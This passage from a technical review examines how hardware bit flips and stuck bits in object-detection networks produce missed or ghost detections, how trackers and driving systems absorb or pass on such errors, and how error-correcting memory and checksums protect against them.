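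The area figures for Faster R-CNN are odd too. Weight faults on KITTI removed 29.6% of the true detections but vacated 85.8% of the area that the fault-free boxes had covered. The average box size barely changed, from 5,000 to 4,900 pixels, so a loss of mainly large objects doesn't seem to explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the share of lost detections is the safer number to use.

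In the same campaign, average precision could change by much more or much less than the share of corrupted images. A single weight fault per inference lowered YOLOv3's AP50 on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only 3.2% of the 1,000 images had corrupted detections. If each of those 32 images had 59 ghosts, together they would add about 1,900 false boxes with a confidence near 1. For Faster R-CNN on the same dataset, neuron faults corrupted 0.7% of images and changed AP50 by less than 0.1%. If those images lost a third of their true detections, the whole dataset would lose about 0.2% of them.

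### Which bits do the damage

Flips in the high exponent bits, which produce ghost detections, also erased real ones. In the images they corrupted, these flips removed about 47% of the true detections on average, and up to 90% in some models. Qutub and colleagues saw no effect from flips that turned a 1 into a 0, since those do not produce large values.

Flips in lower exponent bits can also erase some detections, and the corruption rates suggest that this matters. A random flip hits bit 30 one time in 32, or 3.1% of the time, but in the setup with the highest rate, weight faults corrupted 4.2% of inferences. Bit 30 alone cannot account for that, even if every flip in it changed the detections. It could account for the 1.5% to 1.8% measured for Faster R-CNN if about half of its flips did so.

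Flipping bit 25 of a weight of 0.02 from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 16, to 0.32. This is an ordinary value for a weight, so it won't fill the feature map with huge values, but it could push a borderline pedestrian's confidence score below the threshold. A campaign that flips only bit 30 to save time would miss such cases.

Bit-30 flips in activations between 1 and 2 also cause most of YOLOv3's infinities and NaNs. Their 0.9% rate corresponds to about 29% of the flips in bit 30, so at most about 29% of YOLOv3's activations are in that range. The true share is probably lower, because some finite errors overflow in later layers.

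### Weights and activations

Weight faults were about twice as likely as neuron faults to silently corrupt the output for an image. One reason is that a convolution uses each weight at every position. Another is that ReLU sets many activations to exactly 0, and flipping bit 30 of a 0 in this number format gives only 2. Trained weights are rarely 0, so the same flip can make nearly all of them huge.

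The reported ratio is much larger for image classifiers. According to Qutub and colleagues, the fault-injection framework Ares showed that activations were 50 times more resilient than weights. At first sight, detectors seem to depend on their activations far more than classifiers do.

The two ratios measure different things, however. Ares flips many bits at once and measures faults by the bit error rate, the fraction of all bits that are wrong. Its factor of 50 presumably compares the error rates that a network tolerates in its activations and in its weights. The factor of 2 compares the chances that one flip changes the output. At the same bit error rate, a network that stores many more weights than activations also receives many more weight faults.

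Single-fault results for a classifier are a fairer comparison. When Geissler and colleagues tested ResNet-50, the failure rate was 1.8% for weight faults and 1.3% for neuron faults, a ratio of 1.4. That is close to the ratio for detectors, so most of the gap between ratios of 2 and 50 probably comes from the method rather than the task.

### Do transformers resist faults better?

Syed and colleagues compared two transformer-based detectors, DINO-DETR (2022) and Lite-DETR (2023), with YOLOv3 and SSD. They used COCO, KITTI and the driving dataset BDD100K, and ran about 3.3 million inferences, including runs with protections. Some experiments flipped one bit per inference and others flipped ten. They concluded that the transformers are inherently more resilient and recommended them where robustness against bit flips matters.

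Weight faults lowered DINO-DETR's AP50 on KITTI from 86.9 to 81.6, a loss of about 5 points. YOLOv3 lost 55 points on the same dataset in the earlier campaign by Qutub and colleagues. Confident ghost detections sharply reduce average precision, so the difference suggests that DINO-DETR produced far fewer of them.

The evidence that transformers fail less often is weaker. Without protection, neuron faults corrupted 4.5% of Lite-DETR's inferences, and the highest rate for any of the transformers was about 6%. These faults were limited to the nine sign and exponent bits. Rescaled to all 32 bits, the rates are about 1.3% and 1.7%. Both are within the range that Qutub and colleagues found for convolutional detectors, although the transformer rates count inferences that produced infinity or NaN and the earlier range does not.

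The bigger problem is where the faults went. In YOLOv3 and SSD, Syed and colleagues injected them into the convolutional layers, which make up nearly the whole network. In the transformers they injected them only into the linear layers of the attention blocks. There are 48 of these layers, four in each of 12 blocks:

- one computes the positions from which a query collects features (the sampling offsets),
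- one computes how much each position counts (the attention weights),
- one prepares the features for collection (the value projection),
- one processes the collected result (the output projection).

If they have the usual dimensions of deformable attention, these 48 layers hold about 2.8 million of DINO-DETR's 48 million weights, so the comparison leaves out roughly 94% of the model. Much of the rest is a ResNet-50 backbone, an ordinary convolutional network that presumably reacts to faults like any other. Syed and colleagues injected faults into one layer of the backbone, but only to trace how the values spread, and did not count corrupted detections.

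Layer normalization may still make attention blocks more robust than convolutions, though Syed and colleagues did not test this. Transformers usually apply it after attention, rescaling each vector according to its own spread. If one number in a vector of 256 is enormous and the others are small, normalization reduces it to about 16. This destroys the vector's information but prevents the huge value from reaching the next layer. YOLOv3 uses batch normalization, whose scaling factors are fixed after training, so it would pass the huge value on.

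The campaign also compared the four kinds of attention layer. Each kind's vulnerability to neuron faults was about the same across datasets and in both transformers. Vulnerability to weight faults depended on the variant of attention, which differs between DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR. If the neuron-fault result holds for other models, engineers could reuse a detector's vulnerability profile after retraining it on new data, at least for neuron faults. In the convolutional detectors, Syed and colleagues saw no pattern in vulnerability from layer to layer.

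The claim holds when comparing attention layers with convolutional layers, but it remains untested for whole detectors. A fair test would inject faults into every layer in proportion to its size, and would include a convolutional detector from the same years as the transformers.

### Error patterns recorded on a GPU

Passarello's master's thesis from Milan, *A novel approach for error modeling in a Cross-Layer Reliability Analysis* (2023), extended the method of Bolchini and colleagues and used errors recorded on real hardware instead of bit flips. Passarello ran single operations, such as one convolution, on an NVIDIA Ampere GPU and wrote random values into the results of either one thread or all 32 threads of a warp. He recorded which output values went wrong and how, then reproduced these patterns inside YOLOv3 on 300 COCO images. An error counted as critical if it added or removed any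 detection compared with the fault-free run.

In the most vulnerable layer, 37% of the errors from one thread and 78% of the errors from a warp were critical. These rates are much higher than the 0.4% to 1.8% for neuron faults above because every simulated error had already corrupted the output of an operation, and replacing a value with a random one usually changes it more than flipping a bit does.

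Passarello also changed a single number in a convolution's output to test how the kind of wrong value affects the detections. Precision and recall in the table are measured against the fault-free detections.

| The number becomes | Critical errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| another value within the normal range | 1.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| zero | 9.3% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| a value outside the normal range | 47.9% | 86.6% | 64.3% |
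| NaN | 100% | undefined | 0% |

A single NaN always erased every detection, because it spreads through the following convolutions until all values are NaN. A single value outside the normal range was critical almost half the time. The result for zero is puzzling, because zero normally lies inside the range and should do no more harm than any other value in that range.

Layers in the first half of YOLOv3 were about equally vulnerable, and from around layer 61 vulnerability fell almost steadily towards the output. Syed and colleagues saw no such trend, but they flipped bits instead of replaying error patterns, and a single pattern can cover a whole feature map. An engineer protecting only the most vulnerable layers could therefore choose different layers depending on the method.

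The share of errors that were critical also depended on the algorithm used to compute the convolution. A GPU library can compute the same convolution by ordinary matrix multiplication, by a Fourier transform or by a shortcut called Winograd. About a quarter of errors in one thread were critical with matrix multiplication, compared with nearly 60% with the Fourier transform. A Fourier transform computes every output value from every frequency, so one wrong number spreads over an entire feature map. Errors in a warp were critical in 55% of cases with matrix multiplication and 77% with Winograd. All three algorithms give practically the same output on healthy hardware, so a campaign that flips bits in finished feature maps cannot detect these differences.

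Passarello's thesis reports fewer ghosts in YOLOv3 than Qutub and colleagues do. In the thesis, errors in most layers left precision near 95% but sharply reduced recall, so missed objects far outnumbered ghosts. Only errors in the detection blocks, the last layers before the boxes, lowered precision much. Qutub and colleagues found that neuron faults made YOLOv3 lose over 40% of its true detections, but also produced dozens to hundreds of ghosts in the same images.

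Part of the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted NaN errors. Passarello's critical errors include cases where NaN wiped out all detections, while Qutub and colleagues excluded such cases from their silent corruptions. NaN can't explain all of the difference, because single values outside the normal range also reduced recall more than precision. A stricter confidence threshold in the Milan tests wouldn't explain it either, since ghosts with a confidence of 0.99 would still pass. The two teams used different implementations of YOLOv3 and different faults, and nobody has run both kinds of fault through the same implementation. For now, YOLOv3 seems to lose many objects under either kind of fault, but the published results don't establish which details determine whether it also produces many ghosts.

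### Classifiers and detectors under the same faults

Few teams have injected the same kind of fault into both a classifier and a detector. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues did so in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), using permanent faults in the weights. Their classifier was a small LeNet-type network for handwritten digits, and their detector was YOLOv3-tiny, a reduced version of YOLOv3. For each fault, they held one bit of one weight at 0 or 1, ran all the test images and compared the outputs with the fault-free ones.

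The failure criterion had to differ between the two tasks. For the classifier, a fault was unsafe if it changed the top label or moved the top confidence by more than 5%. For the detector, it was unsafe if it changed the number of objects or their labels, or moved the box of the top-ranked object by more than 5%. The box of a pedestrian ranked second could therefore shift by any distance without the fault counting as unsafe. The detector's criterion also ignored changes in confidence unless they made an object appear or disappear, so the two networks' overall failure rates would not be comparable.

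In the classifier, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. Ruospo and colleagues found no such difference in the detector, only a more vulnerable first layer, and suggested that feature extraction plays a different role in detection. A simpler explanation is that they may have compared convolutions with other convolutions. The two layers of YOLOv3-tiny that they list as fully connected have 884,736 and 65,280 weights, exactly the sizes of two convolutions in the published network (3 × 3 × 384 × 256 and 256 × 255). If they are those convolutions, the result doesn't show whether the two tasks differ.

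In both networks, every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit, which agrees with the campaigns on transient faults. The detector's results also depended strongly on the picture. One crowded scene with several horses produced more unsafe faults than the other pictures in every layer, by about 10% in the first, and in one faulty run on that scene the detector reported a single sheep. Injecting about 9,600 faults in a layer is enough to estimate the share of unsafe ones to within one percentage point, but that margin covers only the choice of faults. The detector was tested on only seven pictures, and seven other street scenes could give quite different results.

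Lotfi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2019) studied detectors for vehicles in *Resiliency of automotive object detection networks on GPU architectures*. Ruospo and colleagues say the work combined permanent-fault experiments, neutron-beam tests and a method for judging how critical a fault is. Qutub and colleagues criticize what appears to be the same study because most of its pictures contained only one object. With one object per picture, a detector's task is close to a classifier's, and a test cannot show the partial damage that makes detectors different.

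Saxena co-wrote the paper, and his 2021 slides probably draw on the same experiments. The slides divide the outcomes of beam tests with ECC switched off into silent corruption, "inclusion" and masked, but don't define "inclusion". If the labels follow the order of the numbers, the shares are 29.9%, 56.0% and 14.1% in the beam, and 34.2%, 39.4% and 26.4% for permanent faults in weights. Nobody can compare these shares with the low percentages from random bit flips without knowing which faults the team chose.

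The NVIDIA slides report no silent corruption with ECC on in both main and on-chip memory. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did find critical errors with ECC on. The chips may have had different protection, but the amount of testing also differed. The NVIDIA tests corresponded to 2,000 years of natural exposure, and the other beam study to more than 380,000. Seeing no events in 2,000 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 670 years or so. That is rare for a single car, but at that rate a fleet of a million cars running all the time would have about four events a day.

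Direct tests don't settle whether detectors fail more often than classifiers, but results from separate papers allow a rough comparison. With one weight fault, the failure rate was 1.8% in the classifier ResNet-50 and 1.5% to 1.8% in the detector Faster R-CNN. With one neuron fault, it was 1.3% in ResNet-50 and 0.4% to 0.7% in Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN therefore failed no more often per fault than ResNet-50, even though IVMOD, the metric used for the detector, also counts small changes to the list of boxes as failures. A firmer comparison would use a classifier and a detector with the same backbone and inject the same faults into the shared layers.

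### Why Faster R-CNN did worse in the neutron beam

In the injection results, Faster R-CNN had the lowest rates of silent corruption for neuron faults and produced no ghosts. But in the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, it had silent corruptions more than ten times as often as the YOLO models.

These results answer different questions. In a simplified form,

errors per hour = faults per hour in the hardware the detector uses × share of those faults that change the output.

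An injection campaign measures only the share of faults that change the output, because the experimenter puts exactly one fault into each inference, whatever the size of the network. In a beam, a detector that uses more memory and keeps more of the chip busy also collects more faults. In an invented example, 100 faults occur in detector A over some period and 2% of them change its output, causing 2 errors. Detector B uses much more of the chip, so 2,000 faults occur in it over the same period. Only 0.5% of them change its output, but that causes 10 errors. Detector B fails five times as often, even though each fault is a quarter as likely to change its output. Counting errors per image also puts a slow detector at a disadvantage, because each image spends longer on the chip.

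With ECC on, 25% of Faster R-CNN's silent corruptions in the beam were critical, compared with 61% for YOLOv1. This lower share only partly offsets Faster R-CNN's higher rate of silent corruptions. If the factor of ten applies with ECC on, Faster R-CNN would still have had about four times as many critical errors per hour.

Hardware use explains why the two rankings can differ, but the beam data do not prove that it is the only cause. The beam tests and the injection campaign also differed in their software and in the parts of the chip they reached, and the beam tests used YOLOv1 while the injection campaign used YOLOv3. An engineer choosing between two detectors can use injection to learn how each one fails. To estimate how often each will fail, the engineer also needs to know how much hardware it uses and how long it takes per image.

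An earlier beam study by an overlapping team, *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* (Santos, Pimenta and colleagues, 2019), tested YOLO, Faster R-CNN and a residual network on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. It reports that ECC "dramatically reduces" silent corruptions but does not reduce critical errors. This favours the reading that ECC cut YOLOv1's silent corruptions to 21% of their original number, not by 21%.

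### Newer and multi-task detectors

In a thesis from Turin, *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) injected faults into the convolutional weights of YOLOP (2021). This network detects objects and marks the drivable area and lane lines in one pass. The faults took five shapes, from a single weight to rows, columns and scattered groups. For each shape, he sampled 385 of 204,000 possible scenarios, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

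Faults in rows or scattered groups of weights did more damage than faults in single weights. Lane-line predictions degraded most, while the confidence of the detections dropped comparatively little. Faults mostly distorted shapes and positions and seldom made the detections collapse. A vehicle using such a network could therefore steer by a wrong lane line while its list of objects looks normal, and a fault-injection campaign that checks only the bounding boxes would miss the failure.

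Munir mainly added random noise of a controlled strength to YOLOP's weights, which rarely produces a value near the 10^36 that a flipped exponent bit can produce. The mild effect on detections is therefore not evidence that YOLOP is more fault-tolerant than YOLOv3. His tool can also flip bits, and applying the same flips to both networks would show which one tolerates them better.

None of the injection campaigns by Qutub, Syed, Passarello, Ruospo and Munir covered RT-DETR (a real-time transformer-based detector), the YOLO versions without NMS, detectors with 8-bit weights, or detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Their percentages don't apply to these designs. Weights stored as 8-bit integers lack the exponent bits that caused nearly all the damage in the FP32 campaigns. A detector without NMS has no final step to remove duplicates that a fault creates. A three-dimensional detector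 outputs the distance to each object, which a fault could change while leaving the object's position in the image correct.

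## Following errors through video to the vehicle

Vehicles process video, and most driving systems put a tracker between the detector and the brakes. The tracker is a program that links detections in successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. It typically confirms an object only after the detector has reported it in several frames, and keeps a confirmed object for a few frames if the detector loses it, which engineers call coasting. Such a tracker ignores a ghost that appears in only one frame, and it doesn't lose a confirmed pedestrian when the detector misses them for one frame. However, it will confirm a ghost that appears in every frame, just as it would a real car.

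A transient neuron fault normally affects only one frame, whereas a stuck bit or a corrupted stored weight can affect every frame.

### Ten frames out of fifteen

To find out how often a permanent fault causes lasting errors, Qutub and colleagues ran a simple tracker on YOLOv3's output that follows pixels instead of objects. In each frame, it marks the pixels that boxes cover only in the faulty run. A pixel counts as part of a persistent ghost if it has at least 10 marks in the last 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, which the researchers took as the critical time for reacting to a false target. Because objects move across the picture, the tracker also accepts a pixel if it finds enough marks within 50 pixels of it.

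The table applies the rule to one pixel on an empty road, without the 50-pixel allowance.

| The ghost covers the pixel in | Most marks in any 15 frames | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| one frame | 1 | never |
| every second frame | 8 | never |
| two frames out of three | 10 | from frame 14 |
| every frame | 15 | from frame 10 |

In the third row, the ghost covers the pixel in frames 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 14, so the tenth mark comes after 0.47 seconds. The ghost is absent in frame 15, but the last 15 frames still contain ten marks, so the tracker coasts. If the ghost in the last row stopped after frame 10, the tracker would keep it through frame 15 and drop it in frame 16, when the last 15 frames would contain only nine marks.

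An intermittent fault is more likely to pass the test the more often it produces a ghost. If the probability of a ghost is 25% in each frame, independently of the other frames, fewer than one in 1,000 stretches of 15 frames will have ghosts in at least ten frames. If the probability is 50%, about 15% of stretches will.

A vehicle that used this rule for real objects would also take longer to confirm them. At 50 km/h, it would travel 4.6 metres before confirming a pedestrian detected in every frame. If a fault hid her in every third frame, it would travel 6.5 metres.

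### Stuck bits in a driving sequence

Qutub and colleagues used 126 consecutive frames, about four seconds, from a front camera in the Lyft dataset. They injected 1,000 stuck-at-1 faults into neurons and 1,000 into weights, running the whole sequence with one fault at a time. All the faults were in exponent bits, because faults in mantissa bits had shown no effect on single images. They then rescaled the rates to account for all 32 bits.

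| | Neuron faults | Weight faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that caused a persistent ghost | 1.8% | 3% |
| Faults whose persistent ghosts covered more than 15% of the image on average | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Sticking the highest exponent bit of a weight caused a persistent ghost 96% of the time, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. Since 96% of 1/32 is 3.0%, this one bit out of 32 accounts for practically all the persistent ghosts from weight faults. Their overall rate is also within the 1.5% to 4.2% range for weight faults on single images, so requiring a ghost to appear in ten frames out of 15 evidently filters out few of these errors.

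The pixel tracker doesn't check whether the same box covers a pixel from frame to frame, so it counts ten unrelated ghosts as one persistent ghost if they cover the same patch of road in ten frames. A real tracker that matches boxes by position, size and class might reject them. The 81% therefore measures how much of the picture looks blocked for long enough to matter, but it is a poor guide to how many false objects a vehicle would confirm.

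Persistent misses were much rarer but could be severe. In one example, the missing area was about 62% of the area covered by the fault-free boxes. But the method probably undercounts misses. Like the vacated area on single images, it doesn't count a missed pedestrian hidden under a huge ghost. The tracker also doesn't coast for misses, so a pixel counts only if it is also missing in the current frame.

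Qutub and colleagues tested stuck-at-1 faults but not stuck-at-0 faults, because flips from 1 to 0 had shown no effect on single images. But a high exponent bit stuck at 0 can shrink an activation to almost zero, and in Passarello's tests even a single zero sometimes changed YOLOv3's detections. Stuck-at-0 faults might therefore cause some lasting misses. If they are as common as stuck-at-1 faults and cause no ghosts, the ghost rates for all stuck bits would be half those in the table.

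These results all come from one detector and one four-second sequence. Testing 1,000 faults gives a fair idea of how faults differ, but not of how the rates would change on a crowded street or at night.

### What the rest of the driving system absorbs

A confirmed ghost causes harm only if it changes how the vehicle drives. Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Kayotee*, describe a tool that injects faults into a complete NVIDIA driving system in simulation and follows them through a chain of outcomes. A fault that isn't masked causes a crash, a hang or a silent corruption. A silent corruption may lead to an actuation error, meaning a wrong throttle, brake or steering command. That may breach the safety envelope, which happens when the distance to a collision is shorter than the stopping distance:

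stopping distance = perception distance + reaction distance + braking distance.

For a computer, the perception distance is at most the distance the vehicle travels in one frame, which is 0.8 metres at 55 mph and 30 frames a second. Each further frame in which the detector misses an obstacle adds 0.8 metres, so missing it for 15 frames adds 12 metres to a braking distance of at least 64 metres. The Kayotee paper gives no failure rates because the NVIDIA system is proprietary.

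Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0 in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran 2,400 simulated motorway drives with DriveAV, flipping one or two bits in the result of a GPU instruction in each. The fault changed the actuation commands in 1.9% of the drives, and the software crashed or hung in 7.35%. No silent corruption brought the car within a metre of an obstacle in its path or made it leave its lane. That is reassuring, but with 2,400 drives, the true rate of such events could still be as high as one in 800 at 95% confidence.

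Some of the faults made the system misclassify an object, for example a pedestrian as a vehicle, but the system masked all of these errors before they reached the actuation commands. The number of errors is unclear. The paper gives a rate of 0.02% of injections, which is less than one drive in 2,400, so the figure may count something other than drives. The longest errors lasted eight frames, which is just over a second at the system's rate of 7.5 sensor updates a second and counts as persistent by the half-second standard of Qutub and colleagues.

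Jha and colleagues give several reasons for the masking. New sensor data soon replace a wrong result. The system combines its cameras with LiDAR, so one sensor can make up for an error in the other, and its tracker keeps objects from earlier frames. A controller smooths sudden changes in the commands. DriveAV also has a separate network that detects free road surface, which can keep the car away from an obstacle even after a fault has removed the obstacle from the list.

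The car can also correct itself after a wrong command. A fault that held DriveAV's throttle command at a wrong value for 30 frames made the car speed up, but the car then braked until it had lost the extra speed. A similar 30-frame fault in Apollo led to an unsafe state because it came too late in the drive for the car to stop in time.

To study longer errors, the team wrote wrong values directly into the outputs of software modules for 10 to 100 consecutive frames. These lasting faults caused a few hazards, whereas single faults at random moments caused none. In 10% of cases, corrupting the class of an obstacle in Apollo brought the car closer to an obstacle, or further from the centre of its lane, than in any fault-free run. Removing obstacles from the module outputs had less effect on DriveAV, probably because of its free-space network and tracker.

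### When a single error is enough

Jha and colleagues then searched for moments when a single fault would be dangerous. They recorded a fault-free drive and calculated the safety margin in each frame,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path and d_stop the distance the car needs to stop. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the system's variables influence each other, predicted how a given fault would change the car's speed and direction. If the margin was positive without the fault and the prediction with it was zero or less, the team ran that fault in the simulator.

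They did this for three city drives with Apollo. Each drive had 2,400 frames and 41 possible fault types, or 98,400 combinations. Simulating every combination for one drive would have taken 615 days. In under four hours, the search found 561 candidates across the three drives, and 460 of them caused a hazard in the simulator. Of these hazards, 95% were accidents involving a pedestrian.

The 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. In many of these frames, a pedestrian had just entered the system's model of the scene, and deleting or misclassifying her was enough to create a hazard, presumably because the tracker had no earlier frames of her to use. In others, the car had just begun to brake, and the fault made it accelerate instead. Losing the lane markings was dangerous in a bend with no car ahead to follow. One drive had no critical frames because all the other vehicles were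 in another lane.

The search never selected the object class reported by the camera alone as a value to corrupt. It did select the class that the system assigned after combining the sensors, which accounted for 15% of the 561 candidates. LiDAR probably compensated for errors in the camera's output. A vehicle that relies only on cameras has no such backup, so errors from its object detector may not be masked in this way.

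The 460 hazardous faults make up about one in 640 of all the combinations. This fraction is not an accident rate for bit flips, because the faults were extreme values written directly into the outputs of software modules, and few bit flips in a detector would produce such values.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with real bit flips. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose main network predicts the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path to follow. They flipped two bits at a time in the network's weights because standard error correction can't repair double flips. Pairs chosen at random caused hardly any hazards and no collisions, so testing with random faults alone could easily have made the system look safe. Pairs chosen by a search caused collisions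 in most of the simulated drives. Hazards were more common when the flips took effect while the car was following closely or driving near the edge of its lane. The results can't be divided into ghosts and misses because the network doesn't output a list of boxes.

### From perception errors to failed drives

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) comes closer to connecting detector faults with vehicle behaviour. Its perception network, FastBEV, combines images from several cameras to locate objects in a top-down view. The network ran on an NVIDIA Jetson computer with a planner and a controller, while a simulator supplied the camera images. Yuan and Kurdahi injected one, three or five bit flips into the perception network, the planner or the controller. Flips in perception reduced the share of successful drives least, and flips in the controller reduced it most. This fits the DriveAV results,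 since an error in perception has more steps in which to fade.

Yuan and Kurdahi also dropped some of the camera frames. The table shows the share of drives that succeeded.

| Manoeuvre | 1% dropped | 2% dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

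Dropping a frame is a little like missing every object in it. The cameras delivered ten frames a second, so each dropped frame left a gap of about 0.1 seconds. The system handled such gaps well while following a vehicle, but with 10% of frames dropped it failed in almost half of the overtaking drives. Whether the next frame can be relied on to correct an error therefore depends on the manoeuvre and the system, and this system was much simpler than DriveAV.

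The bit-flip tests record only whether the drive succeeded, not whether FastBEV produced ghosts, missed objects or misplaced them, so nobody can trace a failed drive to a particular kind of detection error.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) starts from the detection errors themselves. It reports 18,356 simulations in which a car crossing a junction without traffic lights had to find a gap between five other vehicles that had right of way. In about half of the runs, the researchers altered the list of vehicles sent to the control software, for example by removing a real vehicle, adding a false one or delaying the information by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds. All three changes significantly increased the odds of a collision.

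As expected, removing a vehicle caused collisions. It is more surprising that false vehicles did too, since they might seem to make a car more cautious. The car may have slowed down or waited for a false vehicle and then met real traffic at a worse moment. The lists came from the simulator's perfect knowledge of the scene rather than from a detector, and the researchers chose the errors themselves, so the experiment shows what a false vehicle can do but doesn't measure how often a bit flip produces one.

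None of these studies follows a bit flip through a detector's boxes and a tracker to the brakes and reports the result at every stage. Such a study would have to run the faulty detector live in the simulation instead of replaying saved boxes from an injection campaign, because once the car brakes for an object that isn't there, its camera captures different images from those in the recording.

### When a ghost is worse than a miss

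The danger of a missed pedestrian depends mainly on how much distance the car has to spare. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It stops in 16.6 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, a detector running at 30 frames a second can miss her for 29 frames and the car will still stop in time. If she is 20 metres ahead, it can miss her for only seven frames. If it misses her for 15, the car will hit her at about 25 km/h.

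The main danger from a ghost is usually a rear-end collision. Suppose another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to braking (1.75 for perception plus 0.75 for reaction, both from the Kayotee paper). If the car in front brakes hard on a motorway for a ghost that persists, the gap closes after 2.4 seconds, and the following car hits it with a speed difference of about 60 km/h. If the ghost disappears after half a second and the car in front stops braking, about 12 metres of the gap remain when the driver behind responds.

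On a motorway with close traffic and a clear lane ahead, a false detection that persists across frames is therefore more dangerous than missing a parked car beside the road. On a street with a pedestrian nearby and no one behind, missing the pedestrian is far worse than stopping for nothing. A needless stop by a warehouse robot usually does little harm, unless the robot is blocking an exit or carrying something that might fall.

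When a detector misses a real object and also reports a ghost object, the ghost may partly cancel the effect of the miss. A car that brakes for a ghost filling most of the picture will probably also stop in time for an undetected pedestrian in the same area. This could happen with YOLOv3 but is unlikely with Faster R-CNN, because its errors were mostly misses, which would give the car no reason to brake.

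The tracker's settings shift the balance between the two risks. If the tracker required five detections in 15 frames instead of ten, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would confirm a pedestrian 2.3 metres earlier. But it would also accept a ghost that appeared in only one frame out of three.

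## Protecting a detector and testing the protection

A tracker can't filter out a false detection that appears in every frame, so engineers also try to stop errors before they reach the tracker, whether in the memory, in the arithmetic, between the network's layers, or in the finished list of boxes. These methods catch different errors, and researchers have tested only some of them on detectors.

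### Error-correcting memory

The most common error-correcting code is SECDED ("single error correction, double error detection"). Each of its check bits records whether a group of positions in a word holds an odd or even number of ones, and every position belongs to a different combination of groups. If the bit at position 5 flips, the checks numbered 1 and 4 fail, and adding those numbers gives the position. A further check on the whole word fails after one flip but passes after two, so the hardware can repair a single flip and report a double one. A 64-bit word needs 8 check bits, or 12.5% more memory, and a 16-bit word needs 6, or 37.5%.

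This protection removes the single-bit flips in stored weights that make YOLOv3 detect many objects that aren't there. It does not correct errors in the arithmetic, and it did not reduce YOLOv1's critical errors in the neutron-beam tests.

SECDED is also less effective when one particle flips several neighbouring bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) simulated strikes on 8-bit weights, assuming that a third of the strikes flip more than one bit. With SECDED, a network could run 1.62 times as long before it needed a fresh copy of its weights if the user accepted a 5% larger output error, but only 1.07 times as long if the user accepted a 50% larger error. The networks were small and predicted numbers, not bounding boxes. SECDED should work better in memories that spread neighbouring bits over different words.

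When SECDED finds two flips, the system can still limit the damage by setting the whole weight to zero. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) propose this in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, using 47.5% more chip area. It should suit detectors because most weights are already close to zero, and replacing 0.02 with 0 is a small change. But the team tested it only on LeNet with handwritten digits. Their main result, accuracy more than 300% higher than with ordinary SECDED, applies when one bit in ten is wrong. The average 16-bit weight then has 1.6 flipped bits, far more than occasional neutrons would cause.

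Single-bit flips in memory protected by SECDED reveal little, because SECDED corrects them. A fault-injection campaign for a chip with this protection should flip two or more bits in the same word, as Zhao and colleagues did with OpenPilot, and inject its other faults into the arithmetic.

### Checksums on matrix products

GPUs compute most convolutions and attention layers as matrix products, and a checksum can verify a product without repeating the multiplication. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes the standard method. Suppose one row of the correct product is 2, 5, 3. The chip uses the input matrices to separately compute what the row should add up to, 10, and a second sum that multiplies each number by its position, 2 + 10 + 9 = 21. If a fault turns the 5 into a 9, the finished row gives sums of 14 and 29, which are 4 and 8 too high. The first difference is the size of the error,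 and dividing the second by the first gives its position, 2. Subtracting 4 from the second number restores the 5.

The repair works only if a row has a single error. If a fault adds 4 to both the first and the third number, the differences are 8 and 16, which again point to position 2. The program would then subtract 8 from the only correct number in the row. Since faults in a GPU's scheduler often corrupt many neighbouring values, repeating the multiplication is safer than repairing the result.

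Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the program must ignore differences below a threshold, which also hides small errors. Gao and colleagues calculate this threshold from the mean, largest and smallest values in the matrices. They had no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. In the 16-bit format BF16, they caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits but at most 20% of those in the lowest. The protected multiplication took 12% longer on average, whereas they put the overhead of duplicating it at over 200%. They tested the thresholds on random matrices, two language models and a vision transformer, but not on a detector.

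With their thresholds, a checksum can miss a zeroed value. For BF16 matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 2,270, while an average element of the product is 256. The checksum would miss one zeroed element, and it would take about nine in the same row to raise an alarm. If the chip compares the sums before it rounds the product to 16 bits, the threshold is about 1,000 times lower, and one zeroed element is enough to raise an alarm.

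Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, point out that these checksums protect operations, not stored parameters. If a weight changes before the chip computes the checksum, both sums include the same wrong weight, so they match. Storing checksums of the weights when the detector is installed would make such changes detectable. The program also has to check for NaN separately, because any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false and would raise no alarm.

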